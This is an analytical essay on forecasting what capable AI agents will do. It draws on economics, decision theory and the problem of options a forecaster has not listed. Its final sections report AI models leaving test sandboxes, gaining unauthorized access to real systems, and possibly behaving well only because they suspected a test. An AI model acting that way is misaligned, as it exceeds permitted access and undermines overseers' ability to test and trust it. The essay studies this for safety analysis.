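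Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. A sufficiently narrow domain can make even a smarter agent containable. For example, people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. At the opposite extreme, a strongly uncontainable agent's strategies rely on facts that people don't know, so people would not recognize a strategy as successful even if they saw it in advance. An 11th-century person who wanted a cooler house could understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but would have no reason to expect an air conditioner to work, even after seeing a sketch of one.

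According to the Arbital entry, an agent can also be unpredictable in a rich domain without being smarter than people. It might search a part of the domain that people find difficult and come up with strange strategies, while being less competent overall. Most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things fit this description, according to the entry. If so, a surprising action is weak evidence of superior intelligence unless the agent also has a record of getting results.

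Arbital proposes assigning at least a one in three chance of uncontainability to every superintelligence whose options are more complicated than outputting proofs for a checker to verify. This figure only makes the words "almost all" precise, and the entry doesn't derive it. But even a much smaller chance would be a problem for a forecaster who needs to be nearly certain.

### Tasks with little room for more skill

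More capability does not always lead to better results. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human performance. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well.

Heninger and Johnson's main example of a task that is too hard is predicting chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Computer simulations of the weather are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than guessing from historical records for the same place. Better measurements help little. Suppose errors doubled every day. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then add only about ten days to the useful forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.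 Measuring it a million times more precisely would add about twenty. Heninger and Johnson argue that quantum physics limits how far better measurements can extend a forecast, since uncertainty about atoms eventually grows into uncertainty about large-scale events.

Easy tasks make an agent predictable, as in tic-tac-toe, but the effect of chaos is less intuitive. Suppose the paperclip agent can either take 6 paperclips for certain or get 10 if it rains in a certain city on a day six months away. It has rained there on that date in 30% of past years, so the gamble is worth about 3 paperclips. An agent would prefer the gamble only if it thought the chance of rain was above 60%.

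In the two-box case, an agent that could read the clues was sure of getting 10. Here no clues are good enough, so agents with very different capabilities all take the 6. The forecaster can predict this choice but not whether it will rain. In chess against Deep Blue, by contrast, the result was predictable but the moves were not.

The prediction still requires one option to be better by a large enough margin that a more accurate estimate wouldn't change the agent's choice. Heninger and Johnson say that people can predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence could be better at this. A superintelligent agent might find that this year's chance of rain is 40% rather than 30%, but this would not change its choice. The same finding would change its choice if the sure amount were 3.5 paperclips.

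Several readers of the essay objected that capable agents can act on chaotic systems as well as predict them. A good pinball player, for instance, tries to keep the ball where they can control it and away from the more chaotic areas. Another reader argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push in the right place can have a large effect later. Others replied that the agent would have to keep measuring and correcting, and would lose control once it lost contact with the system.

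The objection matters for the bet on rain because an agent that can make rain more likely has a reason to do so only if it has taken the gamble. The probability of rain then depends on which option the agent takes, and it might do best by gambling and then interfering with the weather. Chaos makes an agent's choice predictable only when the agent can neither foresee nor control the system's behavior.

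Extra capability can still change an agent's choice in most tasks that people find difficult, including chess, because these tasks are harder than tic-tac-toe but less chaotic than next year's weather.

### Yampolskiy's proof, premise by premise

Yampolskiy's proof is that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions, and so would be equally smart. The proof doesn't specify what kind of task the superintelligence is doing, and each of its premises holds only under certain conditions.

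Anyone who can predict a chess player's moves can also make them, because knowing a move is enough to play it. This inference from predicting decisions to making them is less reliable when the prediction is vague. For example, a person can predict that a calculator will display the product of two long numbers without knowing what the product is. The argument therefore requires a prediction detailed enough for the person to copy the action and early enough to be useful.

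Whether equal decisions mean equal intelligence depends on which decisions are compared. Matching a superintelligence at tic-tac-toe shows only that a person is as good at tic-tac-toe. The remaining premise, that a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, is similarly ambiguous. If "smarter than any person" means better overall, the superintelligence may be no better than people at some tasks, and predicting its decisions in those tasks doesn't contradict the definition. If it means better at every task, no superintelligence can exist, because nothing can play tic-tac-toe better than a person who plays it perfectly.

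The reply to a corner opening is therefore a counterexample to any version of the argument that covers all tasks. A person can predict that a superintelligent agent trying to avoid a loss will take the center. The person is then as good as the agent in that position, which is no contradiction because the agent has no better move available.

Yampolskiy's wording is more careful in places. The paper defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and its later journal version has the subtitle *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. Yampolskiy is right about the weaker claim that people can't accurately predict all of the agent's actions, at least when the agent is better than people at something that depends on its decisions. If its decisions in some set of situations lead to better results than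 any person could achieve, nobody can predict all of those decisions in time to copy them, because anyone who could would achieve the same results.

This version follows from the definitions, but it guarantees only that the forecaster will miss at least one decision. Even one miss may matter. In the ending that takes 262 accurate moves, a player who could foresee 261 of them might still only draw.

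The gap in intelligence alone isn't enough to estimate how many of an agent's decisions a forecaster will predict wrongly. Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the forecaster's beliefs, as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. This estimate is a poor guide without information about the domain. A superintelligent agent's reply to a corner opening in tic-tac-toe causes no surprise, while a strange but incompetent program in a domain with many options may cause a lot.

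The paper also appeals to results from computer science. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behavior, such as producing a specific output. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility states that people cannot predict the complex behavior of some programs without running them. Neither result makes every program unpredictable. For example, a person could check a tic-tac-toe program's move in each of the 5,478 positions. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible physical processes are predictable in descriptions that omit small-scale details.

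Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The surviving claim does not establish this, because safety doesn't always require predicting actions. The checkers program cannot predict a superintelligent opponent's moves, but it will still never lose the game.

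## Explaining choices by the situation: the precedent in economics

Philosophers and economists have long asked a similar question about people: when can someone's situation explain what they do, without our having to study their psychology?

### Popper's situational analysis

The philosopher Karl Popper called this kind of explanation situational analysis and described it in *The Rationality Principle* (1967). An analyst builds a model of a typical situation, including people's aims and what they know about how to achieve them. The analyst then assumes only that people act appropriately to the situation. Popper called this assumption the rationality principle and considered it "almost empty", because nearly all of the explanation comes from the model.

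He also considered the principle false, and gave the counterexample of a flustered driver trying to park where there are no spaces. But he thought it was close enough to the truth that an analyst whose theory fails should blame the model of the situation rather than the principle. This is even better advice for a forecaster studying a superintelligent agent, which makes fewer mistakes than a flustered driver. If the agent does something strange, the forecaster has probably misjudged its goal, its options or what it knows.

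Popper counts the agent's knowledge as part of its situation, however, so his method doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. When the paperclip agent chooses between 6 paperclips and two closed boxes, its situation in Popper's sense depends on whether it can infer what the boxes contain, and the analyst still has to find out whether it can.

Popper's way of explaining mistakes also requires the analyst to know more than the agent. To understand why a general lost a battle, he says, we have to reconstruct a wider view of the situation than the general had. *‘Situational Analysis’ and Economics* (2019) treats this wider view as one of the method's two hallmarks. A forecaster facing a superintelligent agent has the narrower view. *Some Reflections on Popper´s Approach to Rationality* (Ayala and Palacio-Vera, 2015) points out that the analyst can only describe the situation as the analyst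 sees it, so trying to describe it objectively doesn't solve the problem.

Popper did not expect the method to predict single events. He thought it could explain why unemployment among builders rises in the same season every year, but that social scientists could hardly ever predict when unemployment would next rise in a particular region. Forecasting what one agent will do on one occasion means predicting a single event, which he thought was usually impossible.

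### Situations with a single exit

In some situations, differences in knowledge hardly matter. Spiro Latsis, a philosopher of economics, called these single-exit situations in his writing from 1972 and 1976. *Rationality in economics*, an encyclopedia entry by the economist Richard Langlois, uses Latsis's example of a spectator leaving a sports stadium. The spectator could walk to any exit, but a typical spectator will use the one nearest their seat.

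The name is a little misleading because the stadium has many exits, though only one seems worth taking. A spectator who knows that a crowd is blocking the nearest exit will go to another, so the prediction works for spectators with ordinary knowledge but may fail for one who knows more.

Latsis's main example was a firm under perfect competition, where so many sellers compete that none can influence the price. Suppose chairs sell for $50, and the cheapest known way to make one costs $50, including an ordinary return on the owner's investment. A firm that spends $52 per chair loses $2 on each. If it makes 10,000 chairs a year and has $100,000 in reserve, it will run out of money in five years. The owner must maximize profit or fail, so an economist can predict how surviving firms make chairs without knowing anything about their owners' personalities.

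To predict what a particular firm will do, the economist also needs to know that its owner wants to stay in business, since some owners would rather make beautiful chairs for five years. The prediction also depends on what "cheapest known" covers, because an owner who invented a $45 method would have an option the economist had not considered.

In 1994, Debra Satz and John Ferejohn made the more general claim that rational choice theory, which explains behavior by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends, is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained" (quoted in Protevi, 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). Political parties, for example, behave much more predictably than individual voters, because a party that ignores what wins elections will lose them, while a voter can act on a whim with almost no consequences.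 Protevi also mentions peasants on the edge of starvation, who avoid risk because a loss could starve them.

Satz and Ferejohn compared this with natural selection. Competition removes the firms and parties that behave differently, so the pattern remains even if all the individuals change. They warned against drawing conclusions about human psychology from such cases. An owner who cuts costs might love money, or might need the firm to survive so they can support a sick relative.

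Selection works on a population over time, and a single new agent has no failed rivals to learn from. A superintelligent agent could predict that an action would ruin it, but it would avoid ruin only if ruin interfered with its goal. The forecaster therefore has to know something about the goal already and cannot infer it from the agent's situation alone.

### Becker's random shoppers

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker argued that some laws of economics would hold even if people chose irrationally. One such law is that people buy less of something when its price rises. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. A shopper with income *I* spends a random share *α* of it on good *x*, which has price *p*, and the rest on something else. The average amount of *x* bought is

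average *x* = (average *α*) × *I* / *p*

which falls as *p* rises.

For example, suppose shoppers have $60 each and spend a random share of it on onions, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. At $2 a kilo they buy 15 kilos on average, and at $3 they buy 10. But a single shopper might buy anything from 0 to 30 kilos at the lower price and from 0 to 20 at the higher one. If the two purchases are independent, the shopper has a one in three chance of buying more after the price rises. Becker's result predicts the average purchase of many shoppers well but individual purchases badly.

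The formula also assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes, which is reasonable for shoppers who ignore prices. A shopper with a purpose might respond by raising the share spent on onions from 50% to 80%, and so buy 16 kilos instead of 15. The only prediction that holds for every shopper, random or not, is that $60 buys at most 20 kilos at $3 a kilo. This limit applies to a superintelligent shopper too, but it might negotiate a lower price, earn more money or grow the onions.

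The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), concludes that Becker's argument depends on institutions rather than on how people make decisions. Consumers have budgets, and firms cannot make losses forever. An article on Econlib adds that the argument covers only constraints that directly change what people can choose. It also reports the economist Israel Kirzner's reply that not everyone in a market can passively accept the going price, because somebody has to act purposefully for the market to reach an equilibrium. At the equilibrium price, buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer.

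### Gode and Sunder's random traders

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence (Z1) Traders* (1993), the economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder put random agents into a working market. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022), Sunder recalls that the idea came from a course in which students wrote trading programs and asked their teachers to write one too, which Gode and Sunder did in a single line of code.

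In the classroom market, six buyers and six sellers traded a good in what economists call a continuous double auction. Buyers could announce bids and sellers could announce asking prices at any time, and a trade took place as soon as a bid met an asking price. Each buyer knew what a unit was worth to them and each seller knew what a unit cost them, but nobody knew the other traders' figures. Gode and Sunder's program bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value when it was a buyer, and asked for a random amount between the unit's cost and $200 when it was a seller. It could therefore never lose money on a trade, but it did not try to earn more.

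Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a percentage of the most they could have gained. They compared these constrained random traders with human traders and with unconstrained random traders, which might accept a loss. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average results for five markets with different values and costs:

| Market | Random traders, unconstrained | Random traders, never at a loss | Human traders |
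|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result, and then worked out simple cases mathematically. Suppose a seller has a cost of $0, a buyer values the unit at $1, and each names a random price between $0 and $1. The bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time, so a single round has an expected efficiency of 50%. If they can keep trying, the chance that they still haven't traded halves with every round and is below 1% after seven.

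With more traders, some gains are lost when a buyer who values the unit less gets it first. But the loss is small if that buyer values it almost as much, and a buyer who values it much less seldom makes the highest bid. As a result, expected efficiency is at least 81% in a simplified version of the auction.

Gode and Sunder credited the high efficiency to the rules of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losses isn't a market rule. An auctioneer can reject a bid from someone who doesn't have the money, but can't stop a buyer with $100 from paying $90 for something worth $60 to them, because only the buyer knows what it is worth. The objection is correct. Even the "zero intelligence" traders had to know their own values and refuse to lose money, and in market 4 this doubled the efficiency.

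Prices were also less predictable than total gains. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained random traders and 1.70 with people. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), Gode and Sunder themselves reported that the random traders did worse than people on profit dispersion, which measures how far each trader's profit is from the theoretical prediction. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten found that traders with a simple ability to learn came much closer to the human results. A forecaster who knew the market design could predict the total gains well, but not the prices or how the gains would be divided.

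Total gains can depend on how capable the traders are. In 1990, researchers held a tournament between 30 trading programs. The winner, written by Todd Kaplan, let others negotiate, then took the deal when the bid and the asking price were close. In later simulations, more profitable programs became more common over time. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, efficiency was low once Kaplan's program was in the majority, presumably because too few traders were left to negotiate.

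Becker, like Gode and Sunder, could ignore individual choices because random differences mostly cancel out when many choices are added together. With only one agent there is no such cancellation, so the forecaster has to show that the same option is best under any beliefs a sufficiently capable agent might hold.

The constraints must also hold against an agent that looks for ways around them. A random trader will never trade outside the auction or spread a rumor of a price collapse, because its one line of code can only output a price. The experimenters wrote that code, so they knew every option the trader had.

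### The resourceful agent and the speed limit

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling proposed a model of people that makes this problem explicit. In their 1994 account, a person cares about many things, always wants more, makes the best of their circumstances and is resourceful. Langlois (1998) explains in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality* that being resourceful means acting creatively, even by changing one's situation.

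Jensen and Meckling's example is the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in the United States. The law's supporters hoped that people would drive more slowly or travel by other means, and some did. Others broke the law because their time was worth more to them than the gasoline it was supposed to save. They found ways to avoid getting caught, such as warning each other over CB radio and buying better and better radar detectors.

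Suppose a driver values the time saved by speeding at $5 per trip, and there is a 10% chance of a $60 fine. Speeding then has an expected cost of $6, so the driver obeys the limit. If a radio reduces the chance of a fine to 3%, the expected cost falls to $1.80 and the driver speeds. A lawmaker who considered only "obey" and "speed" would have missed the action that made speeding worthwhile, which was using the radio.

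Becker's shoppers could not spend money they did not have, but drivers could still exceed the speed limit. The law only penalized speeding, and resourceful drivers found ways to reduce the expected penalty. A rule is therefore a weaker basis for prediction than a limit on what an agent can do, unless the forecaster knows that the agent cannot evade the penalty.

Jensen acknowledged that the model is poor at explaining self-defeating behavior, and Langlois noted that whole societies can miss opportunities that seem obvious to outsiders. These are reasons to doubt that the model describes people well, but they are much weaker for a superintelligent agent, which would seldom miss such opportunities.

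### Not knowing a quantity and not knowing the problem

Langlois distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Someone with parametric ignorance knows the structure of a problem but not the value of some quantity in it, such as how much a customer would pay. Someone with structural ignorance does not know what kind of problem they face. Langlois argues that economists usually allow for the first and neglect the second. Even the "perfectly informed" people in economic models know only the possibilities the economist put into the model, not the products that somebody might invent later.

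Langlois was writing about the people economists study, but a forecaster can be ignorant in the same two ways. A forecaster who doesn't know which of two boxes holds 10 paperclips is missing a parameter, but can still work out that no agent that wants paperclips will open a box if it can have 11 for certain instead. If the table under the boxes has a drawer with 50 paperclips and the forecaster doesn't know about it, they have the structure wrong. The margin rule, which requires the best option to lead by more than the possible error in the estimates, doesn't help here because the forecaster has made no estimate for the drawer. Theories of unawareness are attempts to describe this kind of ignorance formally.

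## Options the forecaster did not list

Suppose the paperclip agent can do only one thing before its turn ends, and the forecaster doesn't know about the drawer of 50 paperclips under the table. The forecaster predicts that the agent will press the button that makes 2 paperclips. The agent opens the drawer instead, so the prediction is wrong. The forecaster was still right that the agent would not press the button that makes 1.

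### What an incomplete list still rules out

The economist Amartya Sen gave the name property alpha, or contraction consistency, to the condition that someone who chooses an option from a set would also choose it from any subset that contains it. Similarly, the tallest pupil in a school must also be the tallest in their own class.

Let C(*S*) be the options an agent is willing to choose from a set *S*. Property alpha requires that if *x* is in *S*, *S* is part of a larger set *T*, and *x* is in C(*T*), then *x* is also in C(*S*). An agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies this as long as its beliefs and goal stay the same, because the expected utility of an option doesn't depend on what else is available.

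Let *L* be the listed options and *A* the full option set. Suppose the forecaster has ranked the listed options correctly, so that *a* is the only one the agent would choose from *L*. Let *c* be the option the agent chooses from *A*. If *c* is on the list, property alpha implies that the agent would also choose it from *L*, so *c* must be *a*. The agent therefore chooses either *a* or an option that is not on the list.

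This is an exclusion forecast. If the forecaster lists twenty options, the forecast rules out nineteen of them, and the forecaster can make it without knowing what the unlisted options are. It doesn't indicate how likely the agent is to do something unlisted.

The result also depends on the listed options being real. If the second button is broken and only the agent knows, the agent may press the first. And each option has to be a complete plan. An agent might press the first button as one step in a plan to get at the machine's supply of wire, and someone who was only watching the buttons would think the forecast had failed. (This is close to reframing, in which an agent uses a permitted action in a way the forecaster did not have in mind.)

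### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Sen came to doubt that conditions like property alpha are requirements of rationality. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a person who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small piece and a medium one, this person takes the small one. If there is also a large piece, they take the medium one, which violates property alpha.

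A forecaster who had noticed only the small and medium pieces would predict that the person takes the small one, and would wrongly rule out the medium one. The person takes the medium one because a large piece is also available.

An agent that only wants paperclips has no rule against taking the most drastic measure available, but developers might train a security program to follow one. A forecaster who thinks the program can only warn a user or suspend the account will predict the warning. If the program can also shut down the whole network, suspending the account is no longer the most drastic measure, so the program may suspend it.

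Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can also depend on who is choosing. A guest may be glad to be handed the last slice of cake but unwilling to take it.

The usual reply is that these examples describe the options badly. Taking a medium piece is greedy when it is the largest on the plate but not when a larger one remains, so these are two different options. With the options described this way, the cake eater is consistent. The forecaster's result also holds, because "the medium piece, leaving a larger one" was never on the list. But the result is less useful than the forecaster thought, because it rules out taking the medium piece only when that piece is the largest.

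This reply goes too far if it treats every change in the menu as creating new options, because then no choice could ever violate property alpha. *What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, requires any account of options to leave room for people to violate such axioms. A forecaster can handle this by finding out whether the agent's goal refers to the menu. If it refers only to results, such as the number of paperclips, the coarse descriptions are good enough.

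A menu can also give the agent information about its options. Suppose the paperclip agent notices a third button marked "repair". Pressing it makes no paperclips, but its presence suggests that the machine is unreliable. The agent knows that the second button usually jams on unreliable machines, so it presses the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, some writers dismiss such cases because they think property alpha was meant only for menu changes that don't affect the agent's information about how desirable the options are. According to the same entry, it is doubtful that anyone can draw this line without relying on a criterion of the same type as alpha.

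The forecaster can avoid that dispute by ranking the listed options using the beliefs the agent will have once it has seen everything it can do. Property alpha then holds for an expected utility maximizer. But a forecaster who has never seen the third button doesn't know what the agent learned from it.

One source of inconsistency should matter less as agents become more capable. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, studies agents that settle for a good enough option. He shows that weakening contraction consistency in a certain way is equivalent to assuming that the agent doesn't fully perceive its preferences among the available options. A superintelligent agent would presumably perceive them well. But a polite superintelligent agent would still leave the largest piece of cake, so greater capability doesn't remove Sen's objection.

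### More capability, more surprises

For the rest of this section, assume that the agent is consistent and that the forecaster has ranked the listed options correctly. The prediction then fails only if the agent finds an unlisted option better than the best listed one.

A toy model shows how this depends on capability. Suppose there are *m* unlisted options. The agent finds each of them with probability *q*, and each is better than the best listed option with probability *r*. A particular unlisted option therefore spoils the prediction with probability *qr* and leaves it alone with probability 1 − *qr*. If the options are independent of one another, the prediction holds with probability

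(1 − *qr*)ᵐ

Better capability means a higher *q*, since a more capable agent finds more of what it can do. With 200 unlisted options, the prediction holds this often:

| Chance that the agent finds each option (*q*) | If 1% of the options are better | If 0.1% of the options are better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 98% |
| 50% | 37% | 90% |
| 90% | 16% | 84% |

In the middle column, the forecaster, the list and the situation stay the same from row to row. Only the agent changes, and that is enough to turn a fairly good prediction into a bad one. To be right 95% of the time, a forecaster can leave 51 such options off the list if the agent finds 10% of them, but only 5 if it finds 90%.

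The result depends heavily on the assumption that the options are independent. Many unlisted options are variations on one idea, such as the many things an agent could do once it had someone's password. Suppose the 200 options come in 20 groups of 10, and the agent finds either all or none of each group, and either all or none of the group are better than the predicted option. Then there are only 20 chances of a surprise, and at *q* = 90% and *r* = 1% the prediction would hold 83% of the time instead of 16%.

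Whether or not the options are independent, the chance of failure is at most *m* × *q* × *r*. For the weaker agent this is 200 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 20%, so the prediction holds at least 80% of the time. For the stronger agent the product is 180%, which is too high to be a useful bound.

The model may also overestimate how accurately the forecaster can predict the agent. It assumes that an agent is as likely to find a bad option as a good one, but planners search where they expect good options to be. If an agent finds only half of the options the forecaster did not list but 90% of the better ones, the model should use the 90% figure.

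### How many ways there are to win at chess

Nobody can measure *m* directly. In chess as pure logic it is zero, because anyone who knows the rules can list every legal move. It is above zero in a real game between two people. A player who wants to win can choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent, and can also annoy them or bribe them with candy or a promise to let them win later games. The player could also drug the opponent, swap pieces when nobody is looking, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

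Arbital gives a more extreme example, in which a program playing tic-tac-toe might use its computer's transistors as a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. Players can do more than the rules allow, which is why almost all real situations may be rich domains.

A person can write down a list like this in a few minutes, so some of the surprise is avoidable. But the forecaster has no way to know when the list is complete. Lawmakers could have imagined that drivers would use CB radios to avoid speeding fines, but they hadn't planned for it.

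The other quantity, *r*, depends on how good the best listed option already is. Suppose a strong chess program wins 99.9% of its games against an amateur by playing normally. No other option can raise its chances by more than 0.1 percentage points, so it won't cheat if its goal gives any real weight to playing fairly. Against a much stronger opponent, the same program might win 1% of games by playing normally, and cheating could then raise its chances by up to 99 percentage points. Forecasters should therefore expect more surprises when an agent has a hard task and no good permitted way to do it.

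An agent that cares only about winning would cheat even to raise its chances from 99.9% to 99.95%, since nothing in its goal counts against cheating. A forecaster can safely ignore unlisted options that offer a small gain only if the agent has some reason to avoid them.

### Options that a longer list would not help with

A forecaster who thinks harder can add options such as bribing the referees to the list, but not strategies that rely on facts people don't know. Arbital calls an agent's use of such strategies strong cognitive uncontainability.

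Suppose the 11th-century person who wanted a cooler house had, by chance, drawn the exact blueprint of an air conditioner and put it on their list. They would have ranked it near the bottom, because they didn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

So the blueprint would have been a listed option, and the forecast would still have failed. The argument from property alpha depends on the forecaster ranking the listed options correctly, and here the forecaster ranks them incorrectly. In the toy model, adding an option to the list reduces *m* only if the forecaster can tell what the option is worth.

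How often a superintelligent agent would have such options is debatable. Yampolskiy quotes two reasons from Arbital to expect them. The first is that some domains are complicated and poorly understood, such as human psychology, which people have exploited in ways that were often surprising. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, although people had the same brains in both, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

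Yampolskiy also quotes an argument against faster-than-light travel based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. If undiscovered physics allowed such travel, aliens could have reached us more easily, and their absence would be harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence against this particular surprise, but not against others.

The historical argument seems strong to the extent that people are still making discoveries in a domain. It gives forecasters good reason to distrust a supposedly complete list of ways to persuade a prison guard, but little reason to expect exceptions to the conservation of energy. Physics is also better at ruling out results than methods. For example, a forecaster may know that an agent cannot send a message faster than light, but have no idea how many slower ways of sending it are available.

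### Reserving probability for the unlisted

A careful forecaster will leave some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but standard decision theory has no obvious place for it. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version, the decision maker starts with every way the world could be, described in enough detail to determine what each action would lead to. Savage called the simplified description people use in practice a "small world". For example, a traveler choosing between the train and the car considers cost and delays and leaves out nearly everything else.

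Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, extend the theory to people who know that their small world may be missing something. Their example has two medications for the same problem, one in use for some time and one new, each of which either works or fails. Either might also have long-term side effects that nobody can yet describe. Karni and Vierø represent these with a third possible consequence, *x*, which means "none of the above".

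With two possible consequences for each of the two medications, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible outcomes. Adding *x*, a consequence the patient has no description for, makes it 3 × 3 = 9, and five of those involve *x* for at least one medication. Under the paper's assumptions about rational choice, a probability for the outcomes involving *x* and a utility for *x* itself can be inferred from the patient's choices. The utility is low if the patient fears the unknown and high if the patient is excited by it.

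Karni and Vierø also allow the probability of further surprises to fall or rise after a discovery. When explorers mapped a new region of the Earth, less of it remained unknown. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but made scientists realize how much more there was to find out. An agent's unexpected action could likewise lead a forecaster to expect fewer surprises or more. After learning of a drawer they forgot to list, the forecaster has one fewer drawer to overlook, but an unexpected use of radio waves should make them wonder what else the hardware can do.

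The model doesn't quite fit the problem of forecasting an agent. It covers unknown consequences of known actions, and Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work, but the agent may have an action nobody has thought of. From the forecaster's point of view, though, whatever the agent does is a consequence of letting it act, so *x* can stand for "the agent does something unlisted". The result from property alpha leaves only two possibilities, the predicted option *a* and *x*, so a single number specifies the whole forecast.

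Even a small chance of an unlisted action matters. Suppose an operator values the predicted action at 10 and not running the agent at 0. If that chance is 5%, running the agent has an expected utility of 9.5 plus 5% of the unlisted action's average value. The operator should run the agent only if that average is above −190, which is likely when the agent can do little harm but may not be true of a superintelligent agent.

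Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, start from the puzzle that people seem to learn which situations are more likely to surprise them, even though they have no control over what they are unaware of and any growth in their awareness takes them by surprise. A forecaster can do the same by recording how often an agent did something that wasn't on the list, and could use that record to estimate the probability that it will happen again.

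Such a record goes out of date when the agent improves. Suppose an agent that finds 10% of its unlisted options has surprised the forecaster in 4% of cases. In the toy model, when *r* is small, the prediction holds for an agent that finds nine times as many with a probability of about 0.96⁹, or 69%. The rate of surprises is then about 31%, but the forecaster's record still shows 4%.

Some writers think any such number is close to arbitrary. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, an essay about the long-term effects of charitable projects, argues that the possibilities we know about barely constrain how we should model those we don't. On this view a forecaster should use a range. If the chance of an unlisted action is from 1% to 30%, and the operator above values such an action at −50, then the value of running the agent ranges from 9.4 to −8, so the operator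 can't tell whether to run it.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* instead treats unawareness as a shortage of computation: we haven't worked out all the possibilities yet. On this view, the remaining uncertainty is ordinary, and ordinary probabilities can handle it. This is convincing for the bribes and the swapped chess pieces, which anyone could have thought of with more time. It is less convincing for the air conditioner, because an 11th-century person could have thought about it for a lifetime and still lacked the experiments that reveal how gases behave.

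### Unlisted options in tests of AI systems

Incomplete lists have already caused trouble in tests of AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during hacking-ability tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

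The testers had not listed attacks on real systems among the models' options because they believed such attacks were impossible. The barrier they assumed did not exist, so the models did not need a brilliant plan to get past it. The incidents are therefore better evidence that people misjudge which options an agent has than that the agent is good at searching through them.

The search for incidents had the same problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and these contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The rarity is reassuring, though most of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking tests.

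In one set of tests, newer models took unexpected routes less often than an older one, which suggests that capability is not all that matters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the developer placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with some gaps left in it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and another recent model, Opus 5.5, in 3.3%.

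Mythos 5.2 used gaps about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5 had, although it was better at finding them. In a test with 1,829 known software flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Pogorelec that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures.

In the toy model, this happens when *r* falls faster than *q* rises. An agent with *q* = 90% and *r* = 0.1% is slightly more predictable than one with *q* = 10% and *r* = 1%. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to see less value in leaving the sandbox, so fewer of the options it finds would be better than the permitted ones. The toy model treats *r* as fixed while capability grows, which is clearly wrong when developers keep changing a system's goals.

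Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, not because it had come to value the gaps any less. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

Even if the model's restraint is real, the 3.1% does not estimate how often it will do something unlisted. The testers left the gaps in the sandbox on purpose, so they knew where to look when they counted. They could have missed a model that used a gap they didn't know about.

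## Permitted actions used in unexpected ways

A forecaster can list every action an agent can take and still predict the wrong one. An action listed as, say, "press the second button" may have effects that the description leaves out.

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a well-known example of a person who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Hunter writes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that Davidson accepted the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that an action can be intentional under one description but not another. In this case, the person meant to light the room but not to alert anyone.

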